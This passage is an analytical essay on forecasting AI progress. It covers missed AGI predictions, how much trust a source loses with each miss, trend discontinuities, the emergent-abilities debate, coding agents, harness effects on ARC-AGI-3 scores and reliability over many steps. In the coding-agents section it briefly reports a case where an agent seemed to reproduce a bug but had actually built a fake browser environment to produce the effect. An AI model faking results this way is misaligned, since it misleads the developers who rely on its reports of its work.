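These enthusiasts overestimated the public's concern and the results on one benchmark, and underestimated revenue by almost half. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so believing in short timelines is not a sign that someone forecasts badly. We also can't use good benchmark forecasts to determine when AGI will arrive, since people on both sides of that question made them.

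The claim that "such forecasts have mostly failed" is true of forecasts that AGI is near, because AGI has not arrived, but not of AI forecasts in general. On the benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, a person who expected rapid progress did better than one who expected little.

### Claims by executives and forecasts by panels

The organizer of a forecasting panel asks everyone the same question on the same day, defines the event and collects probabilities. The published figure is usually a median, so it reflects unremarkable forecasts as well as striking ones. An executive chooses the event, the date and the occasion, seldom gives a probability, and may be raising money. A record of executives' claims will therefore lean toward early dates even if the average person in the industry is well calibrated.

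AI Impacts guessed that voluntary public statements make human-level AI look less than a decade nearer than surveys do, and that choosing people who are already optimistic adds about two decades to this bias. These were rough estimates, made when most forecast dates were far away. But even a bias of a few years, which hardly matters in a forecast for 2060, is longer than the whole wait in a "six months away" claim.

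*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that people who answer a survey about when AGI will arrive are almost certainly those who already take AGI seriously. Even so, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of AI leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis stands, that happened about a year after the paper came out. The forecast allowed for an event that early, but few readers of the paper would have expected it.

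Executives have so far predicted AGI too early, while panels have often expected AI to reach test milestones later than it did. It is a mistake to cite Musk's missed dates against a panel's median forecast, or to use a panel's surprise at AI's Mathematical Olympiad results to defend an executive who says AGI is a year away.

Panels also have an easier task, because a benchmark score has a trend to extend, while AGI has no agreed scale. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) pointed out that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that longer-term progress in many research fields is remarkably regular. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

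### Which forecasts belong together

The argument from past failure also assumes that the new forecast is of the same kind as the old ones, and the answer depends heavily on who chooses the comparison. A claim made in 2026 that AGI is two years away could be compared with earlier claims that AGI was near, none of which has been right. It could also be compared with forecasts for the tasks that researchers in 2016 gave at least an even chance of being achieved by early 2023, half of which arrived on time. A third comparison is with the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, where progress was faster than most participants expected. A skeptic will naturally choose the first comparison and an enthusiast the last.

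There are good reasons to judge the claims of the 1960s separately from today's. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he said it still seemed possible. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as that machine. Researchers in the 1960s had a few years of experience with small demonstrations. Today's forecasters can compare several generations of models on the same tests, and the models already write most of the code at Anthropic.

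Some modern claims may repeat the old reasoning. Many researchers in the 1960s believed that a machine that played great chess would have captured the core of human intellect. In 1982 *Fortune* described this kind of error as the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and conclude that they are already on the way to a useful, intelligent one. Someone who argues in 2026 that AI excels at mathematics and must therefore soon excel at everything is reasoning the same way. A forecast of "two years" based on that argument is different from one based on measurements of how often AI completes messy work without supervision, so it makes more sense to group forecasts by their evidence than by their decade or wording.

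The 2016 claims don't fit well in either group. The researchers surveyed that year gave a median date of 2056 for human-level AI, so it is too early to call that forecast a failure. It was a cautious forecast and doesn't belong in a list of "failed AI hype". If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, the 2016 date will have been too late. Later surveys have moved toward earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues report that the median in the 2023 survey was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before.

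In 1965, when few forecasts had yet come due, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best early critic of AI, attacked the programming methods the optimists relied on rather than their record. Muehlhauser expected to be unimpressed, but when he read the original he found the criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He guessed that with under 15 hours of study in those years he might have believed the optimists, but with more than 40 he would probably have sided with the skeptics. A forecaster's record is a useful shortcut for people who don't have time to examine the forecaster's reasons.

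### Coffee, rocks and fire alarms

In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander criticized a careless version of the argument, which says that people who fear AI are wrong because people once wrongly feared that coffee would ruin society. Alexander answers that people have also feared things that did happen, so one false alarm can't show whether AI is another. He was writing about the dangers of AI, not its arrival date, but the same answer applies to the claim that one failed forecast of AGI disproves the next.

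A skeptic can reply that many AI forecasts have failed, not just one. This is a fair reply if the skeptic has counted the successes as carefully as the failures. A list compiled by searching for embarrassing predictions will leave out the successful ones. The skeptic can also say that the list is meant only to show that confident people are sometimes wrong. That is true, but it doesn't establish how likely the new claim is.

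In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), Alexander considers people whose job is to notice rare events. A security guard hears a noise every night and decides it is only the wind. He is right almost every night, but a rock with "there are no robbers" painted on it would be right just as often. Another example is a pundit who always says that a new technology won't change much. Such people have excellent records but add no information, because they would say the same thing when the rare event happened.

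Someone who has rejected every "AGI within six months" claim since ChatGPT came out has been right for about eight half-years in a row. That record is weaker evidence that they understand AI than it seems, because someone who simply always said no would have the same record. If AGI had a 5 percent chance of arriving in each half-year, the chance that it wouldn't arrive in any of the eight would be 0.95⁸, or 66 percent. Even at 10 percent, it would be 43 percent.

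Alexander's point is limited because the rock is hard to beat. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A guard who called the police at every noise would be worse than the rock. So saying no by default is reasonable, as long as we don't treat each new correct "no" as independent proof that the event can't happen. But the no-change rule must have done badly on the tournament's AI benchmarks, where scores rose sharply.

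Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for over two decades, makes a broader objection in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He starts with a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only a tenth did when two people working for the researchers sat with them and ignored it. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky argues that there will be no such alarm for AGI, because even leading scientists often think an invention is far away shortly before it exists. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the two of them built a plane that flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, and in 1942 he ran the first one.

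If Yudkowsky is right, the lack of consensus that AGI is near is poor evidence that it is far away. But his examples are technologies that did arrive. Scientists also doubted many ideas that never worked, and those doubts are now forgotten because they were correct. His examples show that a breakthrough can surprise its own inventor, but they don't show how often one is about to happen. His argument would have applied equally well in 1970, when AGI was not close.

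Expert opinion on AI has also been more responsive than the smoke-filled room analogy suggests. No single event forced researchers to agree, but the dates from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved earlier by 2026. Yudkowsky can reply that many of these dates are still a decade or more away, just as Wright's was. Even so, now that the dates have moved, we can examine what evidence changed people's minds, which is more useful than asking whether everyone agrees.

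### How much trust a source loses with each miss

We can calculate how much past misses count against the next forecast. Suppose a source says that an event will happen within a stated period, and we don't know whether the source is informed. Such claims come true 70 percent of the time if the source is informed and 5 percent of the time if it isn't. The 5 percent is how often the event would happen in such a period anyway. We start with even odds that the source is informed.

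An informed source misses 30 percent of the time and an uninformed one 95 percent. Each miss therefore multiplies the odds that the source is informed by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. After three misses, the probability is

0.5 × 0.30³ / (0.5 × 0.30³ + 0.5 × 0.95³) = 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.857) ≈ 3 percent

The chance that the next claim comes true combines the two possibilities:

0.03 × 0.70 + 0.97 × 0.05 ≈ 7 percent

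| Misses so far | Chance that the source is informed | Chance that the next claim comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 24% | 21% |
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 3 | 3% | 7% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 5% |

The skeptic is right that trust should fall quickly. Even a listener who began 90 percent sure that the source was informed should be only 22 percent sure after three misses. But the chance of the event approaches 5 percent and never goes below it, because a claim from a source that we are certain knows nothing should not change our estimate.

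The chance would fall below 5 percent only if the source's claims were evidence against the event. That could happen if, say, an executive promised a breakthrough mainly when research had stalled and investors were nervous. Three misses aren't enough to show this, because an uninformed source would miss three times in a row 86 percent of the time.

The base rate itself can fall as the wait grows, but that drop doesn't depend on who made the forecasts. AGI would have failed to arrive in 2025 even if Musk had never mentioned it, and a listener who had never heard of him should lower the yearly chance by just as much. People who cite his missed dates as proof that AGI is distant confuse his reliability as a forecaster with the evidence from how long AGI has failed to arrive.

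The final answer depends mostly on the base rate. If the event has a 20 percent chance in each period instead of 5 percent, three misses still leave only a 5 percent chance that the source is informed, but the next claim has a 22 to 23 percent chance of being right. Two people can therefore agree that a forecaster is worthless and still disagree about whether AGI is near. They would need evidence about the technology to settle that disagreement.

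The numbers in this example are invented, and real misses need more careful counting. If no breakthrough comes by December, a person who said "this year" in January, April and October has made one mistake, not three, because all three claims depend on the same outcome. The 70 percent figure also assumes informed people can predict the date of a breakthrough well. If an informed source is right only 40 percent of the time, three misses leave a 20 percent chance that the source is informed, and the next claim has a 12 percent chance of coming true.

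When a source is usually late, it is fairer and more useful to keep the predicted event and push back the date than to treat each forecast as simply right or wrong. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code was a miss, but the share at Anthropic did pass 90 percent within a year and a half, which would have surprised a listener who had dismissed him as uninformed. If Amodei's Davos forecast is late by the same factor of three or four, his "6 to 12 months" means between a year and a half and four years. One late forecast is a weak basis for choosing the factor, although Simon's chess forecast also took four times as long as predicted to come true, forty years instead of ten.

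## Incremental and qualitative improvement

A forecaster who predicts a leap within months expects more than an incremental improvement, which is a gain that continues an existing trend on a stated measure. A leap, or qualitative improvement, can mean any of four things:

- a break in a measured trend, when a result comes much earlier than the past rate of progress suggested;
- a new kind of ability, when a system does something that earlier systems couldn't do at all;
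- a use that becomes worthwhile, when people start to rely on a system for work it used to do too badly or at too high a price;
- a change in the economy, when output, wages or employment shift.

A technology can improve sharply on one measure without being able to do anything new. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the SS Great Eastern, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It broke the trend in ship size but did nothing that other ships couldn't do. Its holds never filled, and it ran at a loss for years.

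The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a new kind of ability, but the first planes flew only hundreds of feet, too short to be useful. The Wrights' plane was also slow. Even if it could have crossed the Atlantic, its top speed of about 30 miles an hour would have put it only six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds.

Penicillin was hardly more effective against syphilis than the previous drug, but it was much less unpleasant, so patients were more likely to take it. Grace and her colleagues found no abrupt change in the trends for American syphilis cases or deaths.

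The fourth kind of leap can happen without any of the others. For example, the capacity of transatlantic cables grew smoothly from 1956 to 2018, and that growth helped build an economy that depends on the internet. No single cable broke the trend, and sending messages under the ocean had been worthwhile since the nineteenth century.

### Jumps counted in years

To find out how common breaks in a trend are, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

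size of jump = (new record − last record) / past progress per year − years since the last record

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been two units a year. A new record of 800 is a gain of 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record fell well outside any plausible continuation. In 38 trends, it found 88 jumps of ten years or more, and 39 of them were large. Many came from patchy data, and only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

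| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the ocean | About 350 |
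| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the ocean | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

On average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 1 in 2,000 for any given half-year. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps. Their search started from about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt (AI Impacts, 2019).

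The rate is a reason to doubt anyone who expects a leap merely because leaps happen. But it is weak evidence about AI, mainly because AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress it equals at the earlier pace. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo's team estimated for METR's time horizon, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, so a ten-year jump would multiply the horizon by about a billion. If a new model multiplied it by eight overnight, most people would call that a leap, but AI Impacts' method would count it as one year of progress and leave it out.

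Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a ten-year jump. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend caught Grace's eye. The other was the error rate in an image recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet, which many people credit with starting the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, and that trend covered just two years.

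In this hand-picked sample, the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A benchmark score is more like a single feature than a product's overall value, so we should expect more jumps in benchmarks than in the usefulness of AI.

Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Record temperatures for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 afterwards. But faster progress did not follow the Great Eastern, and on many measures it took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. Grace called the link between jumps and changes in rate a quick observation that needed checking.

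### Why a jump depends on the measure

The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, while a ship needed more than a week. But the ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, so the telegraph was a jump of two thousand years of progress only for short messages, with no progress for long ones. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up.

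Before 1919, planes had been getting faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the 1,600 miles nonstop. The first nonstop flight, that year, was about four times as fast as the best liner, though it set no remarkable record for airspeed.

How far ahead of the trend something appears also depends on the curve we choose. The Great Eastern was 400 years ahead if we expected ship sizes to keep growing by a steady amount or percentage. But British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve that continues the acceleration, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Similarly, two people who agree on every measurement of AI can disagree about whether a new model is a leap if one expects steady exponential growth and the other expects growth to speed up.

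### Emergent abilities

The best-known dispute about leaps in AI is also largely about measures. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. One example was a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until the score jumped at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's LaMDA showed a similar jump at 68 billion.

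People can also misjudge what a leap requires. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of what a word means in context, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training was the cause, and they proposed major design changes. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without those changes.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates most of these jumps. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many tests give a mark only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of getting an answer of L tokens entirely right is p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

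| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Accuracy per token rises by about ten points from each row to the next, while the chance of a perfect answer barely moves at first and then climbs from 11 to 90 percent in two steps. On a test of 100 questions, a model in the first row would probably score zero and seem to lack the ability. The same multiplication applies to jobs with many steps. The table assumes that errors are independent, which real errors aren't, but its curve looks much like the published ones.

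Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on the GPT-3 models with multiplication and addition problems. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement was smooth. When they still marked whole answers right or wrong but used many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and an all-or-nothing mark for multiple choice. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

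Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility in 2022. They found that on six of the tests, the models got better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed flat. They still thought the scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occurred on tests where the model only has to choose a category. But choosing a category is usually all-or-nothing too, which weakens this argument.

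Another reply is that the harsh score may be the one that matters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute concerns what a score shows about mastery of the task as well as the score's mathematical form. A bank can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so exact match is a fair test of whether using a model has become worthwhile. Forecasters also need the number of wrong digits, which is a better guide to when that will happen.

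### Thresholds that survive a change of scoring

Some jumps in performance remain under more lenient scoring. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Schaeffer's explanation works poorly for several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet. The best evidence comes from researchers who trained many models themselves.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Models with the same loss got about the same test scores, whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were school and professional exams and math word problems, the models did no better than chance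 until the loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues also found the threshold with continuous scores, and they explained why one such score, the Brier score, can hide it. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that gives 100 percent to one option at random scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model does better than chance at identifying the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that some jumps disappear, so part of the smooth progress they saw may have occurred without models getting better at identifying right answers.

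However, the threshold Du and colleagues found is where improvement starts, and scores then climbed gradually above chance rather than jumping. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the text they trained on, so it can't be used to predict when a different model will gain an ability. They warned that larger models may have no further thresholds.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that luck can also produce jumps. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating the training from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The split remained under a continuous score. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size.

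Companies can rarely afford to train a large model more than once, so they see only one result at each size. If the chance of success rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent over five sizes, a company will probably see a few failures followed by successes, and the ability will seem to have arrived at a particular size. With different luck, it would have seemed to arrive at a smaller or larger size. But luck isn't the whole explanation, because no model with fewer than three layers learned to handle the longer numbers, and successful models appeared abruptly at three.

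*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what changes inside language models when an ability appears. The researchers used five sizes of the Pythia model, with ten training runs of each and copies saved throughout training. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. Each appeared when the model learned new attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens affect the next one. When the researchers copied these patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

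This is good evidence that some leaps are real changes in the model. But the largest Pythia model in the study had 410 million parameters, and the abilities were very simple. A large model's success at a complicated job probably depends on many such abilities that appear at different times, so its overall improvement could look smooth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that changes inside a model need not happen at the same time as changes in its behavior, or be equally abrupt.

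A model can gain a new ability while the overall trend stays smooth, and a sudden rise in a score doesn't prove that it has gained one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends stating exactly what is growing, which questions the test contains and how it defines success before calling anything emergent. These details would also help readers assess claims about recent AI systems.

### Reasoning models in late 2024

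In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It was much better than the company's earlier models at competition mathematics. Judging whether this was a new kind of ability is easier with a standard set beforehand.

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from soon after Amodei's 2023 forecast of human-level AI, argued that AI had so far succeeded only at tasks a skilled person could do in a few minutes, without going back to revise. More successes at such tasks may be impressive, but they don't show that AI can do a different kind of work, just as nobody expects a tennis player who wins Wimbledon after the French Open to win the Tour de France. The essay expressed doubt that simply making language models larger would get them beyond these short tasks.

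Reasoning models pass only part of that test. They try an approach, find a mistake and start again, but the essay's test was also meant to cover large, open-ended creative work, and o1 was at its best on short problems with a definite answer.

The method was also less new than the results suggested. Wei and colleagues had already reported that models solved more math problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, though this helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. OpenAI trained its model to do at length what users had been prompting earlier models to do since 2022. It is reasonable to say that o1 gained a new kind of ability in mathematics from an incremental change in method. This made some hard problems worth giving to AI, but the extra time and computing were wasted on easy questions. A single model's release is also too small to show up in economic statistics.

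### Coding agents around December 2025

A coding agent is a program that lets a model read files, write code and run tests with little supervision. Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He had been skeptical of agents as recently as October, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. He said agents had since crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

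Other developers noticed a change but dated it differently. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on John D. Cook's blog, describes two large improvements, the first in the summer of 2025 and the second in December and January. By the writer's rough estimate, agents helped with 20 percent of the writer's coding effort in August and about 60 percent after the second improvement. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes increasing use of agents, which became heavy by the middle or later part of a year, apparently 2025. Early on, Luu saw a video in which an agent seemed to reproduce a bug, but the agent had built a fake browser environment to produce the effect.

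These reports best fit the third kind of leap. According to The Decoder, Karpathy could now take on projects that had not been worth the effort before, and a modest gain in reliability can be enough to make such projects worthwhile. The agents had already been writing and running code for months, so their abilities were not new in kind. The reliability each developer needs also varies with the work and how much checking it requires, which would explain why developers date the change differently.

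It is much harder to show that a trend broke in December. Claude's 50-point gain on Anthropic's most open-ended programming tasks covers the six months to May 2026, so most of the improvement could have come in one month, or it could have come steadily at about eight points a month. The developers' impressions can't settle this either, because people have misjudged even whether AI makes them faster. Monthly results on a fixed set of tasks, with the same agent software throughout, would show which happened.

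Even if every programmer had the same experience as Karpathy, the economy would change only if companies turned the extra code into products that people pay for.

### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, requires an AI agent to explore unfamiliar games, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 percent. On 3 September, less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, and 99.9 percent with a custom adapter.

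The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what information the model keeps between moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model using the Standard harness keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The 62.7 percent run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9 percent run about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

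The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and no extra reasoning. That is 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. TNW also admitted that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's Standard harness score of 62.7 percent, which is still eight times Sol's.

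Applying AI Impacts' formula to the Standard scores puts Astra only about three months ahead of the trend. In July, ARC Prize scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at about 30 percent, so the best score had risen by about 30 points in roughly four months, or 7.4 points a month. Astra added another 32.5 points in about six weeks, which would have taken 4.4 months at that rate. The trend rests on two earlier scores, so the jump isn't robust, and a percentage score can be expected to rise fastest in the middle of its range. The pace of the whole series is more astonishing than Astra's jump, but there was no long earlier record to compare it with.

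The case for a new kind of ability is stronger. ARC Prize saw Astra turn unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invent its own shorthand to keep track of them. It used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called its performance "a meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published in *GPT-6 Astra*.

But an older model already had some of this ability. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled, without any change to the model, when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first. The ability therefore seemed to be missing in the spring partly because of a lack of memory.

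Which harness is fairer depends on what the score is for. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is right for comparing models or following a trend. The adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers can use, and it lets the model remember its reasoning from the previous move, as human players do. Someone who takes the first score of a series from one harness and the last from the other will mistake the effect of changing harnesses for a leap in the models' ability.

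Playing these games has no practical use, so neither score shows that AI has become worthwhile for some task or that the economy has changed. The efficiency gains may matter more in practice. TNW reported that, on the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. If longer paid jobs benefit in the same way, some could become worth giving to an AI system even without a new model.

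## How gradual gains can have sudden effects

AI can improve steadily for years and then become useful for a particular job within months, because usefulness doesn't rise in proportion to ability. A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long job. When AI can do every part of a job except one, that part limits the benefit until AI can do it too. And if AI speeds up AI research, progress itself may accelerate.

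### Reliability over many steps

A job that a single failure ruins works like a test answer that needs every token right. If each of 100 steps succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing is p^100. That is 0.003 percent at p = 0.9, 37 percent at 0.99 and 90 percent at 0.999. The number of steps that an agent has an even chance of completing is

steps = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

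Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of job the agent can handle. An improvement from 98 to 99 percent on a test of single steps looks small, but it lets a model manage 69 steps instead of 34.

This table shows what happens if the error rate keeps halving:

| Halvings so far | Errors per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% | Under 0.001% |
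| 1 | 5% | 0.6% | Under 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8% | Under 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 28% | Under 0.001% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 73% | 4% |
| 6 | 0.16% | 86% | 21% |
| 7 | 0.08% | 92% | 46% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 96% | 68% |

Halving the error rate three times raises the chance of finishing the 100-step job from 8 to 73 percent. If each halving takes four months, about as long as Kokotajlo's team thought METR's time horizon was taking to double, the whole rise takes a year. Someone who tries the agent at the start and end of that year will see a leap, even though the error rate per step has kept falling at the same pace as before. The developers who noticed a change in coding agents around December 2025 may have seen something like this.

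The 1,000-step job goes through the same change about thirteen months later. Because jobs differ so much in length, many separate leaps could add up to a fairly smooth change in the economy.

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave language models a simple artificial task along with the plan and all the knowledge it required, so a model could fail only by carrying out the steps badly. Larger models carried out many more steps correctly, even where small models were almost perfect at a single step. But errors were not independent, because models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their own earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this, but models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem.

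Correcting mistakes can greatly improve an agent's success on long jobs. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and repairs a share c of its mistakes, its rate of uncorrected errors per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent with 99 percent accuracy per step that repairs nine in ten mistakes will finish a 100-step job 90 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent without repairs. An agent that learns to run tests on its own work could therefore improve abruptly at long jobs while making as many initial mistakes as before.

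### Ord's half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord applied the constant hazard rate of radioactive decay to AI agents. He suggested that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counted in the time a skilled person would need. One reason to expect this is that a longer task has more steps that could end the attempt. If h is the 50 percent time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

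2^(−t/h)

so h is the agent's half-life. The 80 percent horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, for every agent.

Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit Ord's ratio. METR measured its 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80 percent horizon should have been 93 minutes. The measured figure was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, which makes the ratio 0.09. Although Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50 percent horizon, its 80 percent horizon was about the same as for older models. Part of the gap could be noise, since METR had few long tasks and thought the upper limit of its estimate, over 20 hours, was probably an artifact of limited data. But for the ratio to hold, the 50 percent horizon would have to be only 84 minutes.

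Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his conclusion from that year that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". It also reports an analysis by Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the curve's scale and κ sets its shape. At κ = 1 the hazard is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task continues. Hamilton found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. On this curve, the models' 80 percent horizons would be 0.15 to 0.28 times their 50 percent horizons. Matching the ratio for Opus 4.5 requires a κ of about 0.48, which is between Hamilton's figure for people and his range for models.

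*Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that time horizons can't establish whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Agents tend to fail early on tasks that don't suit them, so the attempts that last longest are mostly at tasks that do. An agent may still become more reliable during a task, perhaps because it is most likely to go wrong early on, when it has to understand what the task requires.

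An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40 percent of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60 percent, with a constant hazard within every task, as Ord first proposed. Averaged over all tasks, its 50 percent horizon is 4 hours 46 minutes and its 80 percent horizon is 28 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. The measured ratio therefore refutes the idea that an agent has the same half-life on all tasks, but not the idea that its hazard is constant within each task. To test for a constant hazard, researchers need to run the same agent many times on the same task and record when each attempt goes wrong.

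An employer who needs 99 percent reliability before leaving an agent unsupervised can't get a useful estimate by extrapolating from METR's two horizons, because different models give very different answers. For Opus 4.5, Ord's original model gives a 99 percent horizon of about four minutes, the example with two kinds of task gives about one minute, and a curve of Hamilton's type drawn through the two measured points gives two and a half seconds.

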